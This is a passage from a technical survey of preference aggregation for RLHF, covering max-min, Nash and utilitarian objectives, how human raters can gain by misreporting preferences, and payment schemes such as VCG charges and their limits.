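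Their remedy is to learn part of the reward from everybody's labels. A shared layer reduces each response to a few traits, and each group has its own weights on those traits. The majority's labels help to determine the traits, so the minority's labels only have to determine the minority's weights.

They tested this on movie reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue. GPT-2 wrote the reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared 70% about positive sentiment and 30% about brevity. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved the maths problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brief ones and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score on the review and maths tasks.

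| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so SharedRep-RLHF and MaxMin-RLHF both fall well short of what perfect information would allow. On maths, SharedRep-RLHF does worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reaches 15%. Perhaps a group with enough labels of its own loses more than it gains by sharing traits with people who want something else. MaxMin-RLHF's maths scores also fluctuate as the minority grows, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. SharedRep-RLHF also assumes that the groups are known.

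Mukherjee and colleagues also prove how many labels are enough. Max-min training adds a requirement that grows roughly like 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group stands out, so halving Δ multiplies that requirement by about 16. Zhong and colleagues found no such extra requirement for their own method, whose error shrinks at the same rate under the average, Nash and max-min objectives. The extra requirement may come from the proof, which requires the learner to identify the worst-off group correctly, even though confusing two groups that are almost equally badly off should do little harm.

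### Mixing policies instead of training again

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the max-min training loop with a step that takes less computation. The developer trains one policy for each group in the ordinary way and then mixes them. To find the mixture's probability for each response, the developer raises each policy's probability to the power of its group's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all responses. For example, suppose there are two possible responses, and one group's policy gives the first 90% of the time while another's gives it 20% of the time. With weights of one half each, the mixture gives that response 60% of the time.

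This works because a max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of the groups' rewards. With the KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted average is exactly such a product. Only the weights still have to be found, which takes far less computation than reinforcement learning.

The method also needs a zero point for each group's rewards, since comparisons don't determine one. Suppose group A's rewards run from 1 to 3 and group B's from 5 to 9. Group A is then worst off under every policy, so max-min training gives A its favourite, even if the difference in level comes only from how the reward models were fitted. Zhong and colleagues subtract each group's lowest reward, which puts zero at its worst response. Wang and colleagues put zero at the best score the group could get from a policy of its own, after the KL penalty.

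Each group's score is zero at that group's best and negative otherwise, so the method minimises the largest shortfall instead of raising the lowest level. A group's score equals −β times the KL divergence of the mixture from that group's own policy. In the example, the method adjusts the weights until the mixture is equally far from both policies, which happens when the mixture gives y 58% of the time.

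Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in place of groups of people. GPT models compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. With β at 0.5, MPO's lowest win rate across the three qualities was 53.1%, compared with 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF and 50.0% for averaging the three trained models. With β at 0.1, the lowest win rates were 46.3% for MPO, 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF and 44.8% for averaging, so every method left at least one quality worse than before training. The MaxMin-RLHF runs used other developers' existing reward models, which may account for some of the gap.

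### Training for Nash welfare and the measures in between

Zhong and colleagues' main method trains for Nash welfare. Like the median learner, it scores each policy by the worst case within a margin of error around the fitted rewards. The developer can switch to the average or the minimum by changing only the last step.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) covers the power means from the average to the minimum. Averages are much easier to train for, so the method turns the problem into a series of weighted averages. The developer sets a target, such as a Nash welfare of at least 3, and finds the point closest to the current utilities that meets it. The direction from the current utilities to that point gives the weights for the next round.

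For example, suppose two groups have utilities of 4 and 1. If the target is a minimum of 2, the nearest point is (4, 2), and all the weight goes to the second group. If the target is a Nash welfare of 3, the nearest point is about (4.46, 2.02), and the second group gets about 69% of the weight. A policy that meets the highest target any policy can reach also maximises the chosen welfare measure. Each round can reuse policies already trained for single objectives, so changing the welfare measure requires almost no new training.

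Xiong and Singh's framework also lets each group have its own rule for trading off the same qualities. One group might care mostly about safety and another about humour. The developer can then look for a policy that meets every group's target, or minimise a combined measure of how far the groups are from their targets. Because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each objective's reward, they assume a known baseline policy that has the same average reward under every objective.

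All of these guarantees depend on the labels being honest, if noisy, reports of what raters want. If a rater labels according to a false reward function, the margin of error surrounds that function, and the guarantee covers welfare as measured by it rather than the rater's true welfare. The limits on harm in impact space have the same weakness.

### How to lie to a max-min learner

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two raters and two responses to show that MaxMin-RLHF rewards lying. The first response has features (½, ½) and the second has (¾, 0). They ignore the KL penalty and assume enough data to learn each rater's weights exactly.

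| | Utility from first response | Utility from second response |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, weights (½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Rater 1's false report, weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the learner chooses the first response because its minimum utility is higher, 0.5 compared with 0.375. If rater 1 claims to dislike the second feature, the first response appears to give that rater a utility of 0, so the learner switches to the second response. Rater 1's true utility then rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

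If the policy can mix the two responses, rater 1 gains less from this lie but still gains. Let q be the probability of the second response. On honest reports, raising q lowers rater 2's utility, which is already the minimum, so the best q is 0. After the lie, rater 1 appears to get 0.75q and rater 2 gets 0.5 − 0.125q. The minimum is highest when these two utilities are equal, at q = 4/7. Rater 1's true utility is then 0.5 + 0.25 × 4/7, or about 0.64, and rater 2's falls to about 0.43.

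Rater 1 can do even better by reporting weights of (½, −½). The second response then appears to be worth only 0.375 to rater 1, and the policy must always choose it to raise that rater as far as possible. Rater 1 therefore gets the full 0.75 by claiming to be dissatisfied with everything.

The lie would be hard to spot in the labels. In direct comparisons of the two responses, rater 1 picks the second 56% of the time when reporting honestly and 68% of the time when reporting based on (1, −1).

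Which false reports work depends on where the learner sets the zero point. The next table shows the effect of the same false report, (1, −1), under three conventions for zero, when the policy can mix the responses.

| Zero point | q if honest | q after the lie | Rater 1's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the features | 0 | 4/7 | rises from 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Each rater's worst response | 1/3 | 1/7 | falls from 0.58 to 0.54 |
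| Each rater's best response | 2/3 | 6/7 | rises from 0.67 to 0.71 |

If the worst response is scored zero, exaggerating backfires because the rater appears to gain a lot from even a small chance of the second response. Understating helps instead. If rater 1 reports a preference half as strong as the true one, q rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the best response is scored zero, as Wang and colleagues do when the penalty is negligible, exaggerating helps because it makes the rater's shortfall look larger. In the earlier mixing example, if the second group exaggerated until its own policy gave y only 5% of the time, the mixture would give y 44% of the time instead of 58%.

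### What each objective tempts raters to misstate

The same two raters can be used to compare all three objectives, with zero fixed by the features.

| Objective | Honest result | Who can gain by lying | A lie that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Second response | Rater 2 | Triple the reported value of both responses |
| Nash | Second response | Rater 2 | Report a value of 0 for the second response |
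| Max-min | First response | Rater 1 | Report a value of 0 for the first response |

Under average welfare, raters gain by exaggerating how strongly they prefer a response. Rater 2 loses 0.125 from the second response while rater 1 gains 0.25, so tripling the reported loss changes the outcome. Under Nash welfare, tripling a rater's reported utilities has no effect because it multiplies the product for each response by the same factor. Tripling wouldn't help rater 1 under max-min either, because it would make that rater look better off.

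To gain by lying under Nash welfare, rater 2 has to change the value of one response relative to the other or move the zero point. For example, rater 2 could report 0.25 less for both responses. The gap between them stays the same, but the second response now appears to lose rater 2 half of their utility instead of a quarter. If the developer fixes the zero independently and the policy can mix responses freely, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen's bound applies, and no rater can more than double their utility by lying.

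Max-min rewards raters for seeming badly off. Exaggerating how badly off they are may be the easiest lie for raters to think of, because it requires no knowledge of how strongly others feel. It also affects honest raters, because a group that pretends to be worst off takes the updates that would have gone to the group that really is.

### One rater among thousands

Having many raters limits one rater's influence on an average much more than on a max-min policy. If raters disagree about one trait and their ideal points lie on a line, the max-min policy is the midpoint of the lowest and highest ideal points. If the highest rater raises their report by s, the midpoint moves by s/2, however many other raters there are, while the mean of n reports moves by s/n. With 1,000 raters spread between 0 and 10, moving the top report from 10 to 20 shifts the midpoint from 5 to 10 and the mean by 0.01.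 To move the mean by 5, the rater would have to exaggerate by 5,000, which any reasonable limit on reports would prevent.

Inferring groups reduces a single rater's influence, because each rater contributes only part of a group's reward model. Suppose each group's position is the mean of its members' reported ideal points, and the policy is the midpoint of the two outermost groups. A rater who shifts their report by s moves the policy by s/60 if they are in an outer group of 30, and by s/6,000 if they are in one of 3,000. The size of the rest of the population still doesn't matter, so raters in a small worst-off group keep a good deal of influence. SharedRep-RLHF probably reduces that influence, but it also lets the majority's labels affect the minority's reward model through the shared traits.

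Groups don't protect against raters who act together. If all the members of a group tell the same lie, the two-rater example applies to them as if they were one person. Raters may also be able to create a group. Suppose there are two equally large honest groups, one choosing a certain response 60% of the time and the other 40%, and a small bloc that never chooses it. The developer has decided on two reward models. Once the bloc makes up about 4% of the raters, the best statistical fit puts the two honest groups together and gives the bloc its own reward model. Max-min training then treats the bloc and the honest raters as two groups with equal standing. A third reward model would fix this case, but the developer would have to know it was needed.

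*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead ties a group's influence to its size, where a group is the raters who share a favourite response. The method uses pooled comparisons, without group labels, to work out which group sizes are possible, and then aims for a policy roughly proportional to those sizes. If a group that makes up a share w of the population lies, the policy can't give its favourite response a probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

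How much protection this condition gives depends on γ₁. If γ₁ is 1, a bloc of 4% cannot push its favourite above 4%, but if γ₁ is 0.5, the limit is 52%. Random dictatorship achieves the stricter limit, but no rule can reproduce random dictatorship from pooled comparisons alone, because populations with different favourites can produce the same data. The condition caps only how over-represented a group can become. Kim and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee strategyproofness, so a rater may still gain by lying.

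### What one comparison per rater can't reveal

Max-min and Nash training also face a problem even when every rater is honest. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average value, but the first scores higher on the egalitarian and Nash measures.

Now suppose each rater compares the two responses once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, half the raters choose the divisive response 73% of the time and the other half choose it 27% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons. If the two responses swapped roles, the win rate would still be one half, but the egalitarian objective would require the opposite choice. A population indifferent between the two responses would also produce the same data.

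A second comparison from each rater adds information about how strong their preferences are. If everyone is indifferent and compares the same pair twice, half of them give the same answer both times. In the divided population, about 61% do. But even unlimited comparisons between these two responses can't show which one is divisive, because half the raters prefer each response by one point whichever one it is. The developer also needs a common reference point, such as a response that everyone values equally, or an assumption that provides one.

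Preferences that are weighted sums of known features can provide it. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each rater with such preferences is still not enough to choose the more egalitarian response. Under mild conditions, two comparisons each reveal the full mix of preferences in the population, and the developer can then optimise any welfare measure. They report a similar result for a different model, in which raters pick the best of three responses. Response times may also help, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. None of these remedies removes the reason to lie, and a rater who knew that speed counted could answer faster to exaggerate a preference.

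MaxMin-RLHF needs several labels from each rater, because one label gives very little information about which group a rater belongs to. This makes it expensive to cover many people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem by having a language model predict most people's labels from their profiles and collecting a limited number of human labels where the predictions seem least reliable.

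The allocation follows a welfare measure. Each person's utility is a score for how accurately the training labels represent them, and lowering one parameter, ρ, moves the objective from the average towards max-min. At ρ = −5, the setting in the main tests, the same improvement counts about 2.7 times as much for someone with a score of 0.6 as for someone with 0.8. If ρ is low enough and only one allocation maximises the lowest score, the objective favours it.

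They tested the trained policies on four collections of simulated people. When the method gave priority to poorly represented people and to a chosen target group, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. Fairness here concerns how accurately the data describe each person's preferences, so someone whose preferences are described perfectly may still dislike the resulting policy. The method chooses its questions before seeing any answers, so raters can't attract more questions by answering falsely, although a misleading profile might attract more.

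### No truthful max-min or Nash learner so far

None of these papers presents a learner that uses raters' labels, gives raters no reason to lie, and provably comes close to the best max-min or Nash welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median learner is nearly truthful, but it optimizes for average welfare and requires independent features. MaxMin-RLHF and its successors optimize for the worst-off group but assume honest labels. The Nash methods also assume honest labels.

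The simple rules from earlier settings still give some guarantees when no utility is negative. Random dictatorship stays within a factor of k of the optimum ex ante if the developer can learn each rater's favourite policy. If the features are independent, setting each one to its midpoint stays within a factor of 2 without any labels. A truthful learner would have to improve on that factor of 2 to justify collecting ratings, unless the developer can use payments to make honesty worthwhile.

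## When raters can be charged or paid

Under the rules discussed so far, a lying rater risks only a worse policy. If the developer can also charge raters, lying can cost a rater more than it gains them. Charges make raters truthful under the utilitarian objective without any loss of welfare, but they barely help under the other two objectives.

### Paying for the loss to others

The standard scheme is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973. The developer chooses the policy with the highest total reported utility, and each rater pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes the other raters. The scheme assumes that raters measure utility in money, so that paying 1 lowers a rater's utility by 1.

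The two raters from the max-min example can illustrate this.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Total | 1 | 1.125 |

The developer returns the second response. Without rater 1, the developer would have returned the first, and rater 2 would have been 0.125 better off. Rater 1 therefore pays 0.125 and keeps 0.625, which is more than 0.5. Rater 2 pays nothing, because the developer would have returned the second response without rater 2 too.

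Without charges, rater 2 could get the first response by tripling both reported values. With charges, rater 2 would have to pay 0.25, the amount rater 1 loses, for a gain of only 0.125.

Honest reporting is always a rater's best strategy under this scheme. A rater's utility after the charge equals their own true utility plus everyone else's reported utility, minus an amount the rater can't affect. If the rater reports honestly, the developer maximises the sum of those two utilities.

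The utilitarian ratio is therefore 1 for any number of raters and responses, but the raters are 0.125 poorer in total. It is hard to return the money without giving them new reasons to lie. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) restates a 1977 theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that no rule can at once make honesty a best strategy, always maximise total utility, leave everybody willing to take part, and have payments that add up to zero.

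A developer who can afford it may instead pay every rater a fixed fee and subtract the charge from it. The fee doesn't affect honesty because it doesn't depend on the rater's report.

### Charging groups for fine-tuning

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to groups that share one language model, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The developer then chooses the policy that maximises

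w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ − D(policy, initial model),

where wᵢ is the size of group i, vᵢ is the expected reward of each member, and D is a penalty for moving away from the initial model, such as the KL divergence.

To calculate a group's charge, the developer removes that group's rewards from the objective but keeps the penalty. The charge is the highest score the remaining terms could reach, minus their score under the chosen policy.

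For example, suppose two groups have one member each. Group 1 values response A at 1 and response B at 0, and group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. The initial model gives each response half the time, and the penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 1.

| Size group 1 claims | Probability of A | Charge | Reward minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

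If group 1 claims to have two members, it gets more of its favourite response, but the higher charge leaves it no better off than if the developer had trained only for group 2.

Sun and colleagues prove that without charges, groups usually have a reason to lie. For instance, a group whose rewards are all positive but not all equal can gain by understating its reward for the response it likes least. With the charges, a group can do no better than to report its rewards and size honestly, and no honest group ends up with negative utility.

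Under common penalties, including KL divergence, any other truthful payment rule for the same policy differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The guarantee also holds approximately when the developer's reward estimates contain small errors. If every estimate is within ε of the reported reward, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting.

Calculating the charges exactly requires one additional training run for each group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first is to compare the final model only with checkpoints saved during its own training, but those checkpoints depend on the reports, so truthfulness is no longer guaranteed. The second is to stop the additional runs early, which preserves truthfulness but may make some charges negative.

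The charges were tested on Llama-2 7B with two groups, one preferring harmless answers and the other humorous ones, and on a summarisation task. To save computation, the developer chose from a fixed set of mixtures of trained models. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its preferences, but the charges cancelled the gain.

In another simulation, a group of 4 valued helpfulness, a group of 5 valued harmlessness and a group of 3 valued humour. The table shows what happened when the group of 4 overstated its size.

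| Claimed size | Value to group 1 | Charge | Value minus charge | Value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True size | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| Doubled | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| Tripled | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without charges, the first group would more than triple its value by doubling its size, and the total would fall by a third. These figures are calculated from reward scores, so they don't show whether real departments or hospitals would understand the charges well enough to report honestly.

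### Charging for probabilistic opinions

In *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask raters for probabilities instead of choices. A rater who slightly prefers the first of two answers might report (0.6, 0.4). The developer pools the raters' probabilities into one distribution and trains the model on answers drawn from it.

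One pooling rule takes the lowest probability that any rater gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one rater's opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). The lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pooled opinion is (1/3, 2/3). If the first rater instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the pooled opinion becomes the (0.6, 0.4) that rater wants.

Park and colleagues choose the distribution with the smallest total divergence from the reported opinions, and charge each rater for the extra divergence their report causes the others. Raters then do best by reporting their true opinions, if each rater's loss is the divergence between their opinion and the pooled one.

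If two raters hold the opinions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and the loss is KL divergence, the pooled opinion is their average, (0.4, 0.6). The first rater has a loss of 0.08 and pays a charge of 0.09. Reporting (1, 0) instead would move the pooled opinion to (0.6, 0.4) and eliminate the first rater's loss, but it would raise the charge to 0.33.

Different divergences lead to different pooling rules, indexed by a parameter α. The rule is the ordinary average at α = 1 and the geometric average at α = 0, and it approaches the lowest-probability rule as α becomes very negative. The family might therefore cover the utilitarian, Nash and max-min objectives.

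The welfare that Park and colleagues maximise is always a sum over raters, and α only changes how they measure each rater's loss. The lowest-probability rule uses the lowest probability for each answer, which isn't the same as the worst-off rater's utility. A developer who chooses α for fairness also assumes that raters' losses follow the matching divergence. If they don't, the charges will be wrong and raters may again gain by lying.

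### Why charges can't rescue max-min

Sun and colleagues note that their charges don't work for Nash welfare or MaxMin-RLHF, because those objectives aren't sums. For max-min, no other charges work either, because raters who care more about a response are willing to pay more for it, but max-min gives them less of it.

Suppose rater 1 values A at v and B at 0, and rater 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. The max-min policy makes their expected utilities equal, so it gives A a probability of 1/(1 + v). Raising v from 1 to 3 lowers this probability from 1/2 to 1/4.

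Let t₁ and t₃ be the charges for reporting 1 and 3. Honesty requires two things:

- A rater who values A at 1 must prefer the honest outcome, so 1/2 − t₁ ≥ 1/4 − t₃. The charge for reporting 1 can exceed the other charge by at most 1/4.
- A rater who values A at 3 must also prefer the honest outcome, so 3/4 − t₃ ≥ 3/2 − t₁. The charge for reporting 1 must exceed the other charge by at least 3/4.

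No charges satisfy both conditions. The general principle is weak monotonicity, which here means that raising the reported value of one response, with everything else fixed, can't make that response less likely. *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) describes weak monotonicity as necessary for truthfulness with payments in any setting.

Monotonicity also limits how well any truthful rule can do on max-min. Suppose five raters each value a private favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. If one rater's value falls to 0.01, the max-min policy gives that rater's favourite a probability of about 96%. A truthful rule with a ratio of 2 must give it at least 48%, and by monotonicity it must still do so when the value rises back to 1. The same holds for all five favourites, but five probabilities of at least 48% add up to more than 100%, so no truthful rule can achieve a ratio of 2.

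With k raters and a value below 0.01, the same argument rules out every ratio below k. Random dictatorship achieves a ratio of k ex ante without payments, so the egalitarian price is exactly k with or without them. This derivation requires at least k responses and utilities that can take any non-negative value.

Computer scientists have found a similar loss in scheduling, where a rule assigns tasks to machines and pays their owners, who privately know how long each task takes. The goal is to minimise the load on the busiest machine. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) shows that, even with payments, no deterministic truthful rule for n machines can guarantee a load below n times the lowest possible. For randomised truthful rules, *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) proves that this factor is at least (n + 1)/2. Owners care only about their own tasks, so these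 bounds don't apply directly to a shared policy.

Moving the zero point helps max-min only when there are two responses. If each rater's best response is given a value of zero, the developer minimises the largest shortfall from it, and the probability of A in the two-rater example becomes v/(1 + v). This probability rises with v, so suitable charges can make honest rating each rater's best strategy.

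With three responses, this version fails too. Suppose rater 1 values A, B and C at 1, 0 and 2, and rater 2 values them at 2, 3 and 0. The policy always returns A, which gives each rater one less than their highest value. If rater 1's value for A rises to 2, A gives rater 1 their highest value, and the policy lowers the probability of A to 2/3.

### Why charges add nothing to Nash

Nash welfare fails for a different reason. Rescaling a rater's reported utilities doesn't change the Nash policy, so it can't change the charge either. Otherwise, every rater would report on whichever scale had the lowest charge.

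In the two-response example, rater 2 can gain 0.125 under the Nash rule by reporting a value of 0 for the second response. A charge of 0.125 for that report would remove the gain. But a rater whose utilities are 1,000 times as large would gain 125 from the same report and pay the same charge.

No single charge can deter an advantageous lie at every utility scale. If a rater gains g from a lie without payments, a rater whose utilities are c times as large gains c × g, which exceeds any fixed charge when c is large enough. A Nash rule that raters can manipulate without payments therefore remains manipulable with them. This assumes that rescaling a report doesn't move its zero point and that utilities can be arbitrarily large. If the developer knows an upper limit on what raters would pay, some charges might deter some lies.

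Charges don't make it easier to approximate the Nash policy either, provided the rule can be randomized and we score it ex ante. Take any truthful rule with charges, and suppose the developer first multiplies each report by a random factor from an enormous range, with every order of magnitude equally likely. This can't worsen the Nash ratio, because the factors cancel. As a rater's stakes grow, a truthful rule can only move the policy towards what that rater wants, and the total movement is bounded. At almost every order of magnitude, the policy therefore barely responds to the stakes, and the charges, apart from any fixed fee, are tiny compared with the stakes. In the limit, the developer can drop the charges and still have a truthful rule with at least as good a guarantee.

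### Roberts' theorem

These results fit a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state it for rules that choose one of at least three responses, can choose any of them, and allow raters to have any values. If some payments make such a rule truthful, it must choose the response a that maximises

λ₁u₁(a) + λ₂u₂(a) + … + λₖuₖ(a) − κ(a).

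The developer must fix the weights λ and the response costs κ in advance. Sun and colleagues' objective has this form, with group size as part of the report and the penalty as the response cost. A developer can also give a vulnerable group a larger fixed weight. Max-min doesn't have this form, because the weights that make a max-min policy optimal depend on what the raters report.

The theorem can fail if values have known limits, as Mishra and Sen show with an example where values lie between 0 and 1. But they also prove that if each rater's values can lie anywhere in an open interval, a truthful rule that treats all responses alike must still maximise a weighted sum. This rules out deterministic max-min and Nash rules even with bounded values. Policies that use chance still need the earlier derivations.

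Without payments, the utilitarian price is also k if utilities can be any size. A truthful rule can't distinguish a favourite worth 1 to a rater from one worth 1,000, so to get a lower price it would have to give all k private favourites a high probability at once.

| Objective | Price without payments | Price with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | k | 1 |
| Egalitarian | k | k |
| Nash | at most k | same as without payments |

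These are ex ante ratios for a list of at least k responses, with non-negative utilities of any size.

### Sharing the benefit

The egalitarian result changes if the developer can observe how much each rater actually benefits and take a share of that benefit. *Implementation with Contingent Contracts* (Deb and Mishra, 2014) uses an example in which rater 1 may have either of two sets of values.

| | First response | Second response |
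|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, high values | 3 | 5 |
| Rater 1, low values | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 2 |

Max-min returns the first response if rater 1 has high values and the second if rater 1 has low values. A high-value rater would therefore claim to have low values, and ordinary charges can't prevent this without making a low-value rater lie.

Now suppose anyone who reports low values must give up half of what they actually gain. A high-value rater gets 3 by being honest and 2.5 (half of 5) by lying. A low-value rater gets 1 either way.

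Deb and Mishra prove that contracts of this kind work for any welfare measure that never falls when someone's payoff rises, as long as there are finitely many possible sets of values and the rule breaks ties consistently. Both max-min and Nash welfare qualify. A developer might use such a contract with a company whose revenue from the model is easy to audit. It wouldn't work if the payoff were a chatbot user's satisfaction, which the developer can learn only by asking.

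### Would payments work in practice?

The same amount of money matters more to some raters than to others. A wealthy rater may offer $50 to avoid a mild annoyance, while a poor rater can offer only $20 to avoid serious harm. The rule would then favour the wealthy rater, even though it is supposed to maximise average welfare.

Wealth can also undermine truthfulness. The usual charges rely on a payment lowering a rater's utility by the same amount whichever response the rater gets. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, note that budget limits and risk aversion violate this condition. They prove that, with at least three responses, allowing preferences that violate it even slightly can leave dictatorships as the only deterministic truthful rules that can return every response.

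Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, replies to part of the objection by arguing that truthfulness requires only a way to fine each person on a continuous scale, and that the scale can differ between people, so no common currency is needed. A developer could charge one rater in money and another in waiting time. But the rule would then add dollars to hours, so the developer would have to decide how many dollars an hour is worth.

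Hired contractors may not care which policy results. A fixed fee can keep their pay positive after any charges, but a contractor with no stake in the policy can avoid all charges by claiming to be indifferent between every pair of responses. That claim is honest about the contractor's own interests, but it gives the developer no information about which response is better. The scheme therefore suits raters whom the model will affect.

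Many of those people are users whom the developer can't easily bill. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose the charges through taxes, or that a large AI company could adjust what it pays raters. Billing is simpler for the departments and hospitals that Sun and colleagues describe, which already have to divide the training cost.

Charges also don't stop raters from lying together. Suppose two raters each value A at 1 and B at 0, and a third values B at 5 and A at 0. If everyone is honest, B wins. If the first two both claim to value A at 10, A wins, and neither pays anything, because A would have won with only one of their reports. One person with two accounts could do the same.
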